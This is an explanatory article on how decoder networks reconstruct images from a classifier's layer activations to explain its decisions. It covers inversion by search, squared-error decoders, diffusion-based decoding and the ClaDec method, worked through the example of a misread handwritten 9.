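# Decoder reconstructions as explanations of image classifier decisions

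## What is a reconstruction explanation?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label for it, such as "cat" or "7". Most classifiers today are neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and nobody can tell why a picture got its label by reading the weights. A reconstruction explanation is a picture that a second network, the decoder, produces from the classifier's internal activity. A person compares this picture with the original, and what was kept, changed or lost is meant to show what the decision was based on. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained such decoders to study which information a network preserves. Schneider and Vlachos (2020), in *Explaining Neural Networks by Decoding Layer Activations*, then proposed using a decoder to explain what a classifier does with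 an image.

In *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts*, Schneider and Vlachos (2022) gave a classifier a handwritten 9 from MNIST, a standard collection of digit images, and the classifier labelled it a 7. They then used decoders to redraw the digit from successive stages of the classifier's processing. Three stages before the end, the redrawn digit still looks like a 9, although its loop does not quite close. One stage later, the gap is wider and the figure could pass for either digit. At the last stage, the drawing is a 7. An observer can tell from the label alone that the classifier was wrong, but the drawings also suggest that the error arose as the 9's loop opened during processing.

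### Encoder, decoder and error

The stages are the network's layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using its weights and passes on a new list. The first list is the image, with one number per pixel (three in a colour picture), and the last holds one score per class, so ten for the ten digits. The numbers a layer produces for an image are its activations, and together they form the layer representation, written $L(X)$ for an image $X$ and a layer $L$. In *Perception Visualization*, Giulivi, Carman and Boracchi (2022) decode from a layer with 7 × 7 × 2,048 activations, about 100,000 numbers that a person can't interpret by looking at them.

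The part of the classifier that runs from the image up to the chosen layer serves as the encoder. The decoder works in the opposite direction: it takes $L(X)$ and produces an image $\hat{X}$, the reconstruction. To train it, researchers run many images through the classifier, record the activations, and adjust the decoder's weights until its drawings come close to the images that went in. "Close" usually means a small squared reconstruction error,

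$$\sum_i (X_i - \hat{X}_i)^2,$$

where $i$ runs over the pixels. A pixel of brightness 0.9 that the decoder redraws as 0.6 adds 0.09 to the sum.

The classifier's weights stay fixed while the decoder trains, so the decoder can use only whatever information the classifier's layers retain after being trained to label images. In an autoencoder, by contrast, the encoder and decoder train together solely to reproduce images, so the encoder can learn to keep whatever helps reconstruction.

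Training a decoder with squared error can make its reconstructions blurry. Suppose two sorts of 9 produce exactly the same activations, equally often, one with ink at a certain pixel (value 1) and one without (value 0). The decoder can't tell them apart. If it draws the value $c$, its squared error is $(1-c)^2$ half the time and $c^2$ the other half, and the average is lowest at $c = 0.5$, a grey smudge. In general, the best possible decoder under this error draws the average of all natural images that could have led to the activations, which Dosovitskiy and Brox call the expected pre-image. Blur therefore often means that the activations don't determine what the image looked like there. It can also mean that the decoder is not very good, so Schneider and Vlachos compare each reconstruction with one from a reference autoencoder of the same architecture.

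### Where and what

The redrawn 9 is a local explanation because it concerns one decision about one input, not the classifier's general behaviour. Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, mention a patient who is told that a kidney must be removed and asks the doctor why. The patient wants the reasons for removing that particular kidney, and a lecture on how doctors diagnose kidney disease would do little to answer that.

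For images, a common kind of local explanation is the saliency map, an image that gives each pixel a score for its relevance to a prediction. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed it as follows. Let $S_c(I)$ be the classifier's score for class $c$ on an image $I$. Close to one particular image $I_0$, the score behaves roughly like a linear function,

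$$S_c(I) \approx w^{T} I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0},$$

and the size of each entry of $w$ measures how strongly the score reacts to a tiny change in that pixel. For a greyscale picture, the saliency map is just these sizes laid out in the shape of the picture. For a colour picture, each pixel gets the largest of its three values. Later methods, such as the widely used Grad-CAM, compute the scores differently but also end in a map of relevant regions.

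Such a map shows which part of the image the network uses. Rudin (2018) objects in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that this does not tell the user what the network does with that part. Giulivi and colleagues give the example of a photograph that a classifier labels "cat" but that could also pass for "laundry basket". The Grad-CAM maps for the two labels are practically the same, so they do not show why the classifier chose "cat". For the misread 9, a map might highlight the area around the loop without showing whether the activations there correspond to a closed loop or a broken one.

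A reconstruction is meant to supply the missing information about what the classifier detected. In another of Giulivi and colleagues' examples, a classifier mistakes a neon sign for a television, and the reconstruction shows a rectangular shape that resembles a TV screen. A developer can act on this, since it hints that the training images included too few neon signs.

A gradient saliency map is computed from the class score, so it is linked to the classifier's decision, though only for tiny changes to the image. A basic decoder is trained only to match pixels, without using the class score. Its reconstruction shows more content than a saliency map, but viewers must supply the link between that content and the decision themselves.

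When a decoder reconstructs an image, "what the network registered" means what that particular decoder could extract from the network's activations. *Readout Representation* (Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani, 2025) separates what caused a pattern of activity from what someone can read out of it. For example, when a person sees a rope and reports a snake, the rope caused the brain activity, but the content of the report is a snake. The paper defines features $h$ as representing a content $s$ when a readout procedure $\pi$ extracts it, that is, when $s = \pi(h)$. The misread digit fits this definition, since a 9 caused the activations and a decoder reads a 7 out of them. The represented content depends on $\pi$, so a different readout may extract something else from the same activations.

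Researchers judge explanations by two standards that tend to conflict. Fidelity is how accurately an explanation reflects what the classifier does, and comprehensibility is how easily a person can understand it. An explanation that simply returned the original photograph would be perfectly comprehensible but, as Schneider and Vlachos point out, would reveal nothing about the classifier. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) note in *Why Should I Trust You?* that often only a complete description of a model is completely faithful to it, and nobody could read such a description of a large network. They ask instead for local fidelity, meaning accuracy for inputs close to the one being explained.

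Fidelity is easy to measure when the explanation is a small predictive model. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) scores it by how well the small model's labels match the classifier's, whether or not those labels are correct, and *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) still defines it by closeness to the model's predictions. A reconstruction is an image and makes no predictions to compare with the classifier's, so its fidelity has to be measured less directly. The sharpness of the image does not measure its fidelity.

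### Retained, used or supplied

A feature of the original image, such as the blue of a sky, the handle of a bag, or the loop of a 9, may appear in the reconstruction for quite different reasons. These are easiest to see in an example that doesn't involve neural networks.

A woman at a bus stop decides whether to board an arriving bus by the number on its front. If the number were covered, she would not board, so her decision *used* it. Later she also recalls that the bus carried an advertisement for a film. She *retained* that detail, but she would have boarded with a different advertisement too. A friend then draws the bus from her account and adds wing mirrors, which she never mentioned, because buses have them. The friend *supplied* the mirrors. The number, advertisement and mirrors are all drawn in the same pencil, so someone who has only the drawing can't tell which details were used,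 retained or supplied.

The same distinctions apply to a decoder's drawing:

- The layer retained a feature if a decoder can recover it from the activations.
- The decision uses a feature if changing it changes the classifier's output.
- The decoder supplied a feature if the activations leave it open and the decoder filled it in from its image prior, which is what it has learned about images in general.

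Dosovitskiy and Brox give a clear example of a decoder supplying content. They computed simple hand-designed features from greyscale versions of photographs, so the features contained no colour, and trained decoders to redraw the photographs in colour. The decoders often coloured sky, sea, grass and trees correctly, and occasionally painted something the wrong colour. When a lawn came out the correct green, the decoder had supplied the green, but a viewer who compared the lawn with the original would naturally conclude that the features had retained it. A match with the original is therefore not enough to tell whether a layer retained the content or the decoder supplied it.

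Use and retention are related more tightly, but in one direction only. When the chosen layer is the only route to the output, any feature of the image that affects the output must leave some trace in the layer representation, because the later layers have nothing else to work on. That trace may still be invisible in the drawing. Squared error adds up over all the pixels, the gap that turns a 9 into something like a 7 covers only a few of them, and a decoder can smear it at little cost. In the other direction nothing follows at all: the advertisement stayed in memory and made no difference to who got on the bus. (Networks have their equivalents of the advertisement, and a later section takes them up.)

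The decoder drew the final 7 from the classifier's last layer, which holds ten numbers, one per digit. The label is "7" because the number for 7 was the largest. The decoder was trained on thousands of patterns like this one, nearly all of them paired with real sevens. It would probably draw something like a seven from this pattern whatever the original looked like, so the drawing may do little more than repeat the label as a picture.

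The half-open loop reconstructed from the earlier layers is more informative but also more ambiguous. The classifier may have lost the stroke, or the decoder may have turned an untidy 9 into something closer to the digits it was trained on. If a reference autoencoder reconstructs the same digit with its loop intact, the decoder is less likely to be at fault. Reconstructions cannot show whether the loop affected the label. Testing that requires altering the stroke in the original image and checking whether the label changes.

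### The hypothesis underneath

The intuition behind explaining a decision with a reconstruction is that a classifier's layers should preserve in good detail the information needed for classification and gradually lose the rest. Schneider and Vlachos build their method on this idea, and Dosovitskiy and Brox likewise write that networks trained to classify "are expected to discard" information irrelevant to the task. If the idea holds, the information a network retains is nearly the same as the information it uses, and a viewer can take the clearly reconstructed parts of an image as the parts that matter to the decision.

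It clearly does hold in at least one setting. Schneider and Vlachos consider an input of two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and an encoder that outputs only one number, so keeping more detail about one input leaves less room for the other. If the task makes the encoder's output follow $x_2$, a decoder can reconstruct $x_2$ well and $x_1$ badly. An autoencoder with the same limit would encode the mixture of the two that lets it reconstruct both best on average.

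Real layers are often much larger. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one common image encoder turns a colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels, which is 150,528 numbers, into a representation of 14 × 14 × 768, which is also 150,528 numbers. A representation of that size does not have to lose information. Ordinary classification training does not force a loss either, since it penalises wrong labels but does not directly penalise keeping irrelevant detail. Discarding that detail may well be convenient, but a network can label correctly without doing so. Giulivi and colleagues warn that a decoder might then learn to restore the input whether or not the prediction was right, in which case its reconstructions would reveal nothing about the errors.

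The idea that a layer keeps what it needs and drops the rest is a hypothesis, and the early evidence is mixed. Schneider and Vlachos find that reconstructions get poorer towards the output, which fits the hypothesis. Allakhverdov and colleagues find that two similar encoders with different training objectives retain different amounts of the image, so the training objective affects what a layer keeps. But Dosovitskiy and Brox recovered colours and rough object positions even from the final class probabilities, and Onoo and colleagues recovered images from activations they had heavily disturbed with noise. The hypothesis therefore seems plausible as a tendency but doubtful as a rule, and it needs to be checked for each classifier and each layer. The check also depends on the decoder, because a weak one will make almost any layer look more selective than it is. *Understanding Transformer-Based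 Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion* (2024) states that reconstructions reflect a layer's omissions only if the inverting network is powerful enough.

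## What can a decoder recover from a classifier's layers?

The two main ways to turn a layer's activations back into an image are to search for an image that produces the same activations and to train a decoder to predict the image from them. Well-known early experiments with both methods used AlexNet, a 2012 classifier that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. AlexNet's first five layers, CONV1 to CONV5, are convolutional, and their activations form a grid that roughly follows the layout of the image. The next three layers, FC6 to FC8, are fully connected. They have no grid, and each activation can depend on the whole picture. FC8 holds the 1,000 class scores.

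### Searching for a matching image

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, start from random noise and change its pixels until its activations match those of a photograph $X_0$. In slightly simplified form, they look for the image

$$\hat{X} = \arg\min_X \; \frac{\lVert L(X) - L(X_0)\rVert^2}{\lVert L(X_0)\rVert^2} + \lambda R(X).$$

The fraction measures how far the candidate's activations are from the target. $R(X)$ is the regulariser, a penalty on images that don't look like photographs, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. At each step, the procedure computes how a small change to each pixel would affect the total, then adjusts all the pixels slightly to lower it. The procedure needs no second network and no training images.

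The penalty is necessary because many different images produce almost the same activations, and most of them look like nothing recognisable. When Mahendran and Vedaldi weakened the penalty, the search still matched the activations very accurately, but the result barely resembled a natural image. Their main regulariser adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. A jump from 0 to 1 between two neighbours adds 1 to the penalty, while the same change in two steps of 0.5 adds only 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. This steers the search towards gradual changes, which suppresses speckle but also softens real edges. Unsquared differences would add 1 in both cases, and reconstructions made with them developed isolated spikes. A further penalty keeps the pixel values in a normal range.

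Those two penalties are the entire image prior of this method. They contain nothing about grass being green or dogs having two eyes.

Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted every layer for 100 photographs from outside AlexNet's training set. Inverting the first few layers produced nearly exact copies. The reconstructions grew fuzzier but stayed photographically faithful through all the convolutional layers. From the fully connected layers, the search produced arrangements of parts similar but not identical to those in the original. For example, a flamingo became several flamingos, or pieces of flamingo, at different positions and sizes.

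The average error for the last layer was 8.5%, lower than for most earlier layers. The error can be this low for a picture with several flamingos in it because it compares activations, not pixels. In a longer study, *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) explain that they want images that differ from the original but have the same representation, because the differences show what the layer ignores.

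This reasoning works only if the differences don't come from failed searches. To check, Mahendran and Vedaldi ran the search from 24 different noise patterns for each of 24 photographs. Except under the strongest regularisation, the runs ended with almost equal errors (a standard deviation of about 0.02 or less), so the reconstructions matched about equally well. When they passed the reconstructions back through AlexNet, more than 80% received the original's label in most cases with a suitable amount of regularisation. They also compared four reconstructions of an abstract painting from a deep layer of VGG-VD, a larger classifier. All four had similar texture, but the corners, edges and colours were in different places.

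Searches sometimes fail. Onoo and colleagues tried one on CLIP, an image encoder trained to match pictures with captions, using a deep image prior, which restricts the candidates to what an untrained image-generating network can produce. The results were unstable and often a single flat colour, whichever layer they started from. CLIP's early layers are unlikely to have lost the whole picture, so the flat colour is probably due more to the search than to CLIP.

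### Training a decoder on squared error

Dosovitskiy and Brox train a decoder $f$ to minimise the average of $\lVert X - f(L(X))\rVert^2$ over many images. Training takes a lot of computation, but the trained decoder then reconstructs an image in about 5 milliseconds. Mahendran and Vedaldi reported 6 seconds per image for their search.

The general reason why such a decoder draws the expected pre-image takes one line of algebra. Fix one representation $\phi$ and let $m$ be its expected pre-image, in which each possible original counts according to how common it is. For any picture $c$ that the decoder might draw,

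$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert X - c\rVert^2 \mid \phi\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert X - m\rVert^2 \mid \phi\big] + \lVert m - c\rVert^2.$$

If we write $X - c$ as $(X - m) + (m - c)$ and expand the square, the cross term disappears because $X - m$ averages to zero. The decoder can change only the square of $m - c$, which is zero when $c = m$, so the best drawing is $m$. The other term is the spread of the possible originals around their average, which no decoder can remove.

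Take a picture that is a single row of four pixels. Suppose that two images produce the same representation, $A = (0, 1, 0, 0)$ and $B = (0, 0, 1, 0)$, so that the layer registers a stroke but not its exact position. Suppose also that $A$ is three times as common as $B$. The average is then

$$m = \tfrac{3}{4}A + \tfrac{1}{4}B = (0,\ 0.75,\ 0.25,\ 0).$$

If the original was $A$, this smudge has a squared error of $0.25^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.125$. If it was $B$, the error is $0.75^2 + 0.75^2 = 1.125$. The expected error is $0.75 \times 0.125 + 0.25 \times 1.125 = 0.375$. Always drawing $A$ would give an error of 0 three times out of four and 2 the rest of the time, which averages 0.5. The smudge therefore has the lower expected error, even though no original looks like it. The two outer pixels are reconstructed exactly because $A$ and $B$ agree there.

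The weights of ¾ and ¼ did not come from the layer. A classifier's layer normally computes its activations from the image with no randomness, so the representation only determines which images are candidates:

$$p(X \mid \phi) \propto \begin{cases} p(X) & \text{if } L(X) = \phi,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Each candidate image's weight depends on $p(X)$, how common such images are, which the decoder learns from its training pictures. This image prior is therefore part of every reconstruction, even a perfect decoder's. It makes no difference when only one natural image fits the representation, but it determines most of what appears when thousands fit.

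To show the prior's effect, Dosovitskiy and Brox fed their decoders random activations instead of ones computed from photographs, drawing each activation independently from its usual range of values. The decoders for the fully connected layers still produced somewhat realistic images. Decoders from jointly trained autoencoders produced much less natural ones, which Dosovitskiy and Brox take as a sign that decoding AlexNet's features requires a strong image prior.

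### What survives in AlexNet

Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a separate decoder for each layer of AlexNet. The decoder for FC8 passes that layer's 1,000 scores through three fully connected layers and arranges the resulting 4,096 numbers as a 4 × 4 grid with 256 values per cell. Five more layers each double the grid's width and height, producing a colour picture of 128 × 128 pixels.

Reconstructions from the convolutional layers look very similar to the input, but lose fine detail with depth. Reconstructions from FC6 are obviously worse than those from CONV5, with roughly twice the error. Dosovitskiy and Brox divide the distance between original and reconstruction by the average distance between two test images, so an error of 1 means the reconstruction is as far from the original as a random test image would be on average. Reconstructions from FC7 and FC8 are blurry, but they still have the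 right colours and put large objects in roughly the right places.

It's surprising that this much survives. Classifying a dog doesn't obviously require preserving its position or the colour of the sofa behind it, and the fully connected layers have no grid that would force them to keep positions.

Dosovitskiy and Brox changed the hue of a red apple in a photograph to green and to blue, and concluded that a decoder could recover the colour precisely even from FC8. The decoder's prior, learned from ordinary photographs, would be unlikely to produce a blue apple by itself, so FC8 must have carried information about the colour.

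They also tested how FC6 encodes the image by setting every non-zero activation to the same positive number, which erased the strength of each activation and left only the pattern of which units were active. The reconstructions hardly changed, so nearly everything the decoder could recover from FC6 was in this on-off pattern of 4,096 units.

A reconstruction from a deep layer may be blurry because the layer is too small to hold the picture, or because classification training led it to drop detail that would have fitted. To separate these causes, Dosovitskiy and Brox trained reference autoencoders that had the same architecture as AlexNet and its decoder, but let AlexNet's weights change during training. The autoencoders reproduced the input almost perfectly from CONV5, which has only 6 × 6 × 256 = 9,216 activations. Reconstructions from AlexNet with its weights fixed were clearly worse at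 the same layer size, so size can't explain most of the loss at CONV5. The autoencoders' reconstructions from the fully connected layers were also blurry, but much less so than AlexNet's.

The autoencoder gives an approximate upper bound on how good a reconstruction could be from a layer of that shape. The gap between its reconstructions and those from the fixed classifier estimates how much image information was lost through training for classification, though both depend on how well the training went. The autoencoders' error was quite high at CONV1, where one would expect the least loss, and lowest at CONV4. Dosovitskiy and Brox explain that AlexNet's first layer loses detail because it moves across the image in steps of four pixels, while the deeper decoders can learn a better prior and make up for some of that loss.

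### Why the search lost the colours

Dosovitskiy and Brox compared their decoder's reconstructions with those Mahendran and Vedaldi obtained by search. The search produced sharper pictures, but its reconstructions from the higher layers completely lost the colours and positions. The decoder's pictures were blurry but got both roughly right. Both methods used the same layers, so those layers still contained the colour information that the search failed to recover.

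The two methods minimise different things. The search minimises the difference between activations, so it can end at any image whose activations are close to the target. Each run produces one such image rather than a blend of the alternatives, which is why the results are sharp. Nothing in the search favours the most typical image, and a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels does not favour a red apple over a green one.

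Weakly encoded information is probably also part of the explanation. Suppose a layer has only two activations, one of 10 that responds to the shape of an apple and one of 0.1 that responds to its redness. Getting the redness entirely wrong changes the relative error in the search by only about $0.1^2 / 10^2 = 0.0001$, so correcting it barely reduces that error. For a decoder trained on pixels, the wrong colour produces a large error because it affects thousands of pixels, and the decoder can learn to correct it by multiplying the small activation by a large weight.

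The search is therefore better at showing which images a layer treats as equivalent, and the decoder is better at showing what someone could infer about the original. A search result may lack details that are still in the layer, while a decoder's picture may include details that were never there.

### Colours that the features never held

The clearest evidence for that last possibility is still Dosovitskiy and Brox's experiment, in which decoders produced colour photographs from hand-designed features of greyscale pictures. One of these features, the histogram of oriented gradients (HOG), divides a picture into cells of 8 × 8 pixels and records how much brightness changes in each direction within each cell. It describes edges, and normalisation removes most of the information about absolute brightness.

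The decoder got many colours right and occasionally got one wrong, and it left some areas grey, for example on people. All three outcomes would be expected from an average over possible originals. Edges in the pattern of a lawn nearly always belong to something green, so the average is green. Jackets of every colour can have the same edges, so their average is greyish. An unusual object whose edges resemble those of a common object gets the common object's colour.

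Dosovitskiy and Brox repeated this with two other hand-designed features: SIFT, which describes the surroundings of selected points, and local binary patterns, which record which neighbours of a pixel are brighter than it. The decoders for the different features usually produced similar colours. This agreement does not show that the features contained the colour, because all the decoders were trained on the same kind of photographs.

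The HOG decoder also recovered overall brightness very well, reconstructing dark regions as dark. It could have been using a trace of absolute brightness that gets through the normalisation because of a small constant. Dosovitskiy and Brox tested for this by making the input image ten times brighter and ten times darker. The reconstruction hardly changed, so the decoder was not using the trace. They suggest that it instead inferred brightness from indirect signs, for example by following dark-to-light edges across the picture or by using the content of the scene.

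The green of the lawn is still a good guess about the photograph, because the features retained the texture of grass and the decoder had learned that grass is usually green. An object with an unusual colour, such as the blue apple in the AlexNet experiment, can show whether a colour comes from the features or from the decoder, because its true colour differs from the decoder's prior.

### From an average to a sharp sample

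Blurry reconstructions are hard to read, so researchers soon looked for ways to sharpen them. Squared error is a poor measure of visual similarity. *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (Dosovitskiy and Brox, 2016) gives the example of black and white zebra stripes. If a decoder draws the stripes perfectly but shifts them by one stripe, every pixel is wrong, and a plain grey rectangle is only half as far from the original.

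They replaced the squared error with a sum of three terms:

$$\lambda_{1}\lVert C(\hat{X}) - C(X)\rVert^2 \;-\; \lambda_{2}\log D(\hat{X}) \;+\; \lambda_{3}\lVert \hat{X} - X\rVert^2.$$

$C$ is a network that computes features, so the first term compares textures and edges without requiring their exact positions to match. That term alone produces artefacts, for the same reason that Mahendran and Vedaldi needed a regulariser. $D$ is a discriminator, a network trained alongside the decoder to distinguish real photographs from decoded ones, and the second term trains the decoder to produce pictures that $D$ classifies as real. The third term is the earlier squared error, kept because it stabilises training.

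Reconstructions from AlexNet became much sharper. In a comparison of small autoencoders, however, pixel error rose from 15.3% with squared error to between 19.8% and 21.5% with the new loss, depending on the network used for $C$. The error rose because the decoder now generated one realistic possibility instead of an average, and a sharp stripe in the wrong place produces a larger pixel error than a grey blur.

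A diffusion model generates an image by starting from noise and removing a little at each step. *FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) steers one with a classifier's activations. It uses MiniSD, a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion that produces 256 × 256 pixel images, with its weights frozen. It trains a ControlNet alongside MiniSD. The ControlNet is a copy of some of MiniSD's blocks that receives the activations as an additional input and adds its outputs to those of the original blocks. The weights of the connecting layers start at zero, so the combined system initially behaves exactly like MiniSD, and the influence of the activations grows during training.

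The activations come from the classifier's last layer that still has a spatial grid. In ResNet50, an older convolutional classifier, that grid is 7 × 7 with 2,048 numbers per cell. FeatInv enlarges the grid to 32 × 32, and a small convolutional network converts each cell to the 320 numbers that MiniSD uses internally. MiniSD also requires a text prompt, so FeatInv uses the same one for every image, a request for a high-quality picture with no object mentioned. Each classifier needs its own ControlNet, which took 45 to 60 hours to train on two graphics processors.

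Neukirch and colleagues tested ResNet50 and two newer classifiers, ConvNeXt (convolutional) and SwinV2 (a vision transformer), on 10 validation images from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They also trained decoders that received only pooled features, which are averaged over all the grid cells and so lose the layout.

| Classifier | Features | Cosine similarity | Original's top label in top 5 | Same top label | FID |
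|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Full grid | 0.40 | 87% | 63% | 12.32 |
| ConvNeXt | Full grid | 0.61 | 94% | 76% | 7.14 |
| SwinV2 | Full grid | 0.57 | 95% | 81% | 11.56 |
| ResNet50 | Pooled | 0.09 | 47% | 22% | 26.37 |
| ConvNeXt | Pooled | 0.18 | 42% | 18% | 31.01 |
| SwinV2 | Pooled | 0.14 | 47% | 23% | 36.21 |

Cosine similarity compares the activations of the reconstruction with those of the original and is 1 when they point in the same direction. The two label columns show how often the classifier's top label for the original was among its top five labels for the reconstruction, or was its top one. FID compares the statistics of all the generated pictures with those of the real ones, and lower is better. It measures realism rather than accuracy, because it does not compare each reconstruction with its original.

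With the full grid, the ConvNeXt and SwinV2 reconstructions closely resemble the originals, including in colour and fine detail. The ResNet50 reconstructions have the right layout and usually the right kind of object, but often different colours and textures. The pooled versions capture the general subject at best. They also needed much stronger guidance from the text prompt to look natural (a guidance scale of 8 instead of 1.75), so more of what they show comes from MiniSD.

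The label matches are limited evidence of what the decoder recovered, because a reconstruction can match simply by containing a typical member of the right class. As a baseline, Neukirch and colleagues had MiniSD generate pictures from the class names alone. ResNet50 ranked the intended class first for 68% of those pictures, compared with 63% of the reconstructions from its own activations. For ConvNeXt and SwinV2, the baselines were 71% and 72%, and using the activations added only a few points.

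FeatInv's reconstructions match the original activations only loosely, with a cosine similarity of 0.61. For two vectors of equal length, this means that their squared distance is 2 × (1 − 0.61) = 0.78 times the squared length of either one. Mahendran and Vedaldi's search could keep the corresponding figure between 0.1 and 0.2 on AlexNet. The comparison is rough because the classifiers and layers differ, but it suggests that FeatInv achieves its realism partly by giving up an exact match.

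The gap between ResNet50 and the modern classifiers could come from how well each decoder suits its classifier, though Neukirch and colleagues attribute it mainly to the classifiers' features. In one of their ablations, they kept SwinV2 and the layer the same but changed the design of the small convolutional network that feeds the activations into MiniSD. The cosine similarity fell from 0.57 to 0.37, below ResNet50's 0.40.

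### Why one sample is not enough

In the four-pixel example, a squared-error decoder outputs the smudge (0, 0.75, 0.25, 0). An ideal diffusion decoder would produce a sharp image every time, $A$ in three cases out of four and $B$ in the fourth. Its expected squared error is 0.75, twice that of the smudge. This factor of two holds for any representation, as long as the decoder samples the possible originals according to their probability given that representation.

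The smudge at least shows the viewer that the stroke's position is uncertain. Someone who saw only a single sharp picture, with the stroke in a definite place, would conclude that the layer had recorded that place. Drawing several samples from the same activations can reveal this uncertainty, because the stroke will sometimes move, but it may take quite a few samples. The chance that all the samples show $A$ is 0.75 for one sample, about 0.24 for five and about 0.06 for ten. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) made the related point that an average may be less useful than several samples for finding out what a representation leaves ambiguous.

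*Pseudo-Invertible Neural Networks* (2026) uses a diffusion model to reconstruct ImageNet pictures of 256 × 256 pixels from only the 1,000 class scores. Each picture has 196,608 pixel values, so the great majority of its detail has to come from the diffusion model. The paper therefore describes each result as one sample from the set of images that fit the scores.

Samples that agree don't prove that a layer retained something, because the agreement can come from the decoder's prior instead of the activations. If a diffusion model decoded the HOG features of a lawn, it would probably draw green grass every time, although the features contain no colour. Variation between samples shows what the activations and the prior together leave undetermined.

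### Decoding register tokens alone

The pooled FeatInv results show what happens when a decoder loses the layout of a picture. Some recent image encoders also compute features that never had a layout. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and computes a list of numbers, called a token, for each. Some also compute a few register tokens, which belong to no patch and help with computations about the whole image. In *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026) trained a decoder that receives only the four register tokens of DINOv2, an encoder that learned from unlabeled images and is not itself a classifier.

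The resulting pictures recover some colour and texture, for example of grass or clouds, but lose most of the objects and their arrangement. Drexlin and colleagues chose the examples from a single training run after looking at the outputs, so the examples illustrate the effect but do not measure it.

Other experiments in the paper measured what the registers add to the patch tokens. Even with every patch token in its original position, a simple linear model explained 57% of the variation in images' average colour from the patch tokens alone, and 66% when the registers were added. In a full decoder that already received all the patch tokens, adding the registers lowered the mean squared pixel error by about 3%. Drexlin and colleagues also recoloured an image and gave the decoder the original's patch tokens with the recoloured version's registers. The reconstruction's average colour shifted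 towards that of the recoloured version, so the decoder was using the registers.

The patch tokens may still have contained the colour. Drexlin and colleagues trained another network to predict the registers from the patches. The decoder reconstructed images better with these predictions than with average registers or registers predicted for other images, but not as well as with the real registers. Much of the information was therefore already in the patches, and the registers made it easier for the decoder to extract. Drexlin and colleagues add that registers may not be needed for classification, even though they help to reconstruct the image.

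## How does a decoder explain a single decision?

A reconstruction shows what a decoder could recover from a layer, but when it differs from the original image, a viewer can't tell whether the classifier or the decoder caused the difference. Schneider and Vlachos designed ClaDec, short for "classifier-decoder", to help separate these two causes. A ClaDec explanation consists of the original image, a reconstruction from the classifier's layer, and a reconstruction from a reference autoencoder with the same architecture.

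### How ClaDec works

The procedure has five steps:

1. Train the classifier as usual, or take an existing one, and freeze its weights.
2. Choose a layer $L$ to explain, or some of the neurons in it.
3. Train a decoder with squared error to reproduce images $X$ from $L(X)$. Its output is the reconstruction $\hat{X}_E$.
4. Build a reference autoencoder from the same encoder and decoder architectures, and train both halves together to reproduce images. Its output is $\hat{X}_R$.
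5. Pass the image in question through both systems and compare $X$, $\hat{X}_E$ and $\hat{X}_R$.

Each layer needs its own decoder and reference autoencoder. After training, explaining another image takes only one pass through each system.

Schneider and Vlachos tried this on VGG-11 and ResNet-10, small versions of two common convolutional designs, using 32 × 32 pixel images. In their VGG, the convolutional layers shrink the image to a single grid cell with 512 activations, and a final layer turns these into one score per class. The decoder doubles the width and height five times to get back to 32 × 32. Earlier layers have larger grids, so their decoders need fewer doublings.

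A difference between the original and the classifier's reconstruction can be attributed to the classifier only if the reference does not show it too. For example, if the stripes of a photographed shirt appear in the reference but not in the classifier's reconstruction, the classifier probably lost them, since the reference suggests that a decoder of this design can draw stripes from a layer of this size. If the stripes are missing from both, the decoder may be unable to draw them, and the comparison gives no information about the classifier. If both show stripes, either the classifier's layer retained them or its decoder supplied them. When the reference is almost identical to the original, Schneider and Vlachos drop it and compare only the other two images.

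The rule prevents some false conclusions, but a difference that passes it may still not come from the classifier. In the reference autoencoder, the encoder learns to pass on the stripes in whatever form the decoder handles best, but the classifier's layers were not trained to do that. They might contain the stripes in a form that this decoder can't extract, and the three images would then look the same as if the stripes had been lost. Training a larger decoder on the same layer would help to distinguish these cases, because if the stripes reappeared, the layer probably contained them.

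The reference is also only an approximate upper bound. Schneider and Vlachos decoded ResNet layers on CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs. For the earliest of these layers, the reference had a higher error than the classifier's reconstruction (0.005 against 0.003), although errors this small hardly matter to a viewer.

### The 9 that became a 7

A misclassified 9 that Schneider and Vlachos decoded from a ResNet shows how to apply the rule layer by layer. The 9's loop is slightly open in the reconstruction from the third-last layer and more open in the one from the second-last layer. The reconstruction from the last layer is a 7.

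The reference reconstructions of MNIST digits are much more accurate than the reconstructions from the classifier. Averaged over the test images, the reference error is 0.0002 for the ResNet's third-last layer and 0.0004 for its second-last layer, compared with 0.0045 and 0.0148 for the classifier. A decoder of this design can therefore reconstruct digits almost perfectly from layers of this size, and the opening in the loop satisfies the rule.

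A 6 in the same experiment supports this. It also has a loop, and the decoders for these two layers redrew it with high accuracy. They can evidently draw a loop from this classifier's activations, so the gap in the 9 probably comes from something particular to the 9's activations.

The 7 reconstructed from the last layer may show little more than the label. At that layer, even the reference's reconstruction of the 9 differs visibly from the original, and the classifier's reconstructions of the other digits also become more typical of their class.

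The decoder draws an average, so the widening gap in the middle layers suggests that the 9's activations increasingly resemble those of digits with an open loop. Schneider and Vlachos reasonably conclude that the change to a 7 was already emerging before the last layer. But the reconstructions don't show whether the gap caused the error, because the digit may also have had an unusual slant or stroke thickness.

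Some of the apparent gradual change from a 9 to a standard 7 across the three drawings could come from the decoders themselves. A separate decoder produced each drawing, and decoders for later layers usually have less information, so they have to rely more on the average digit.

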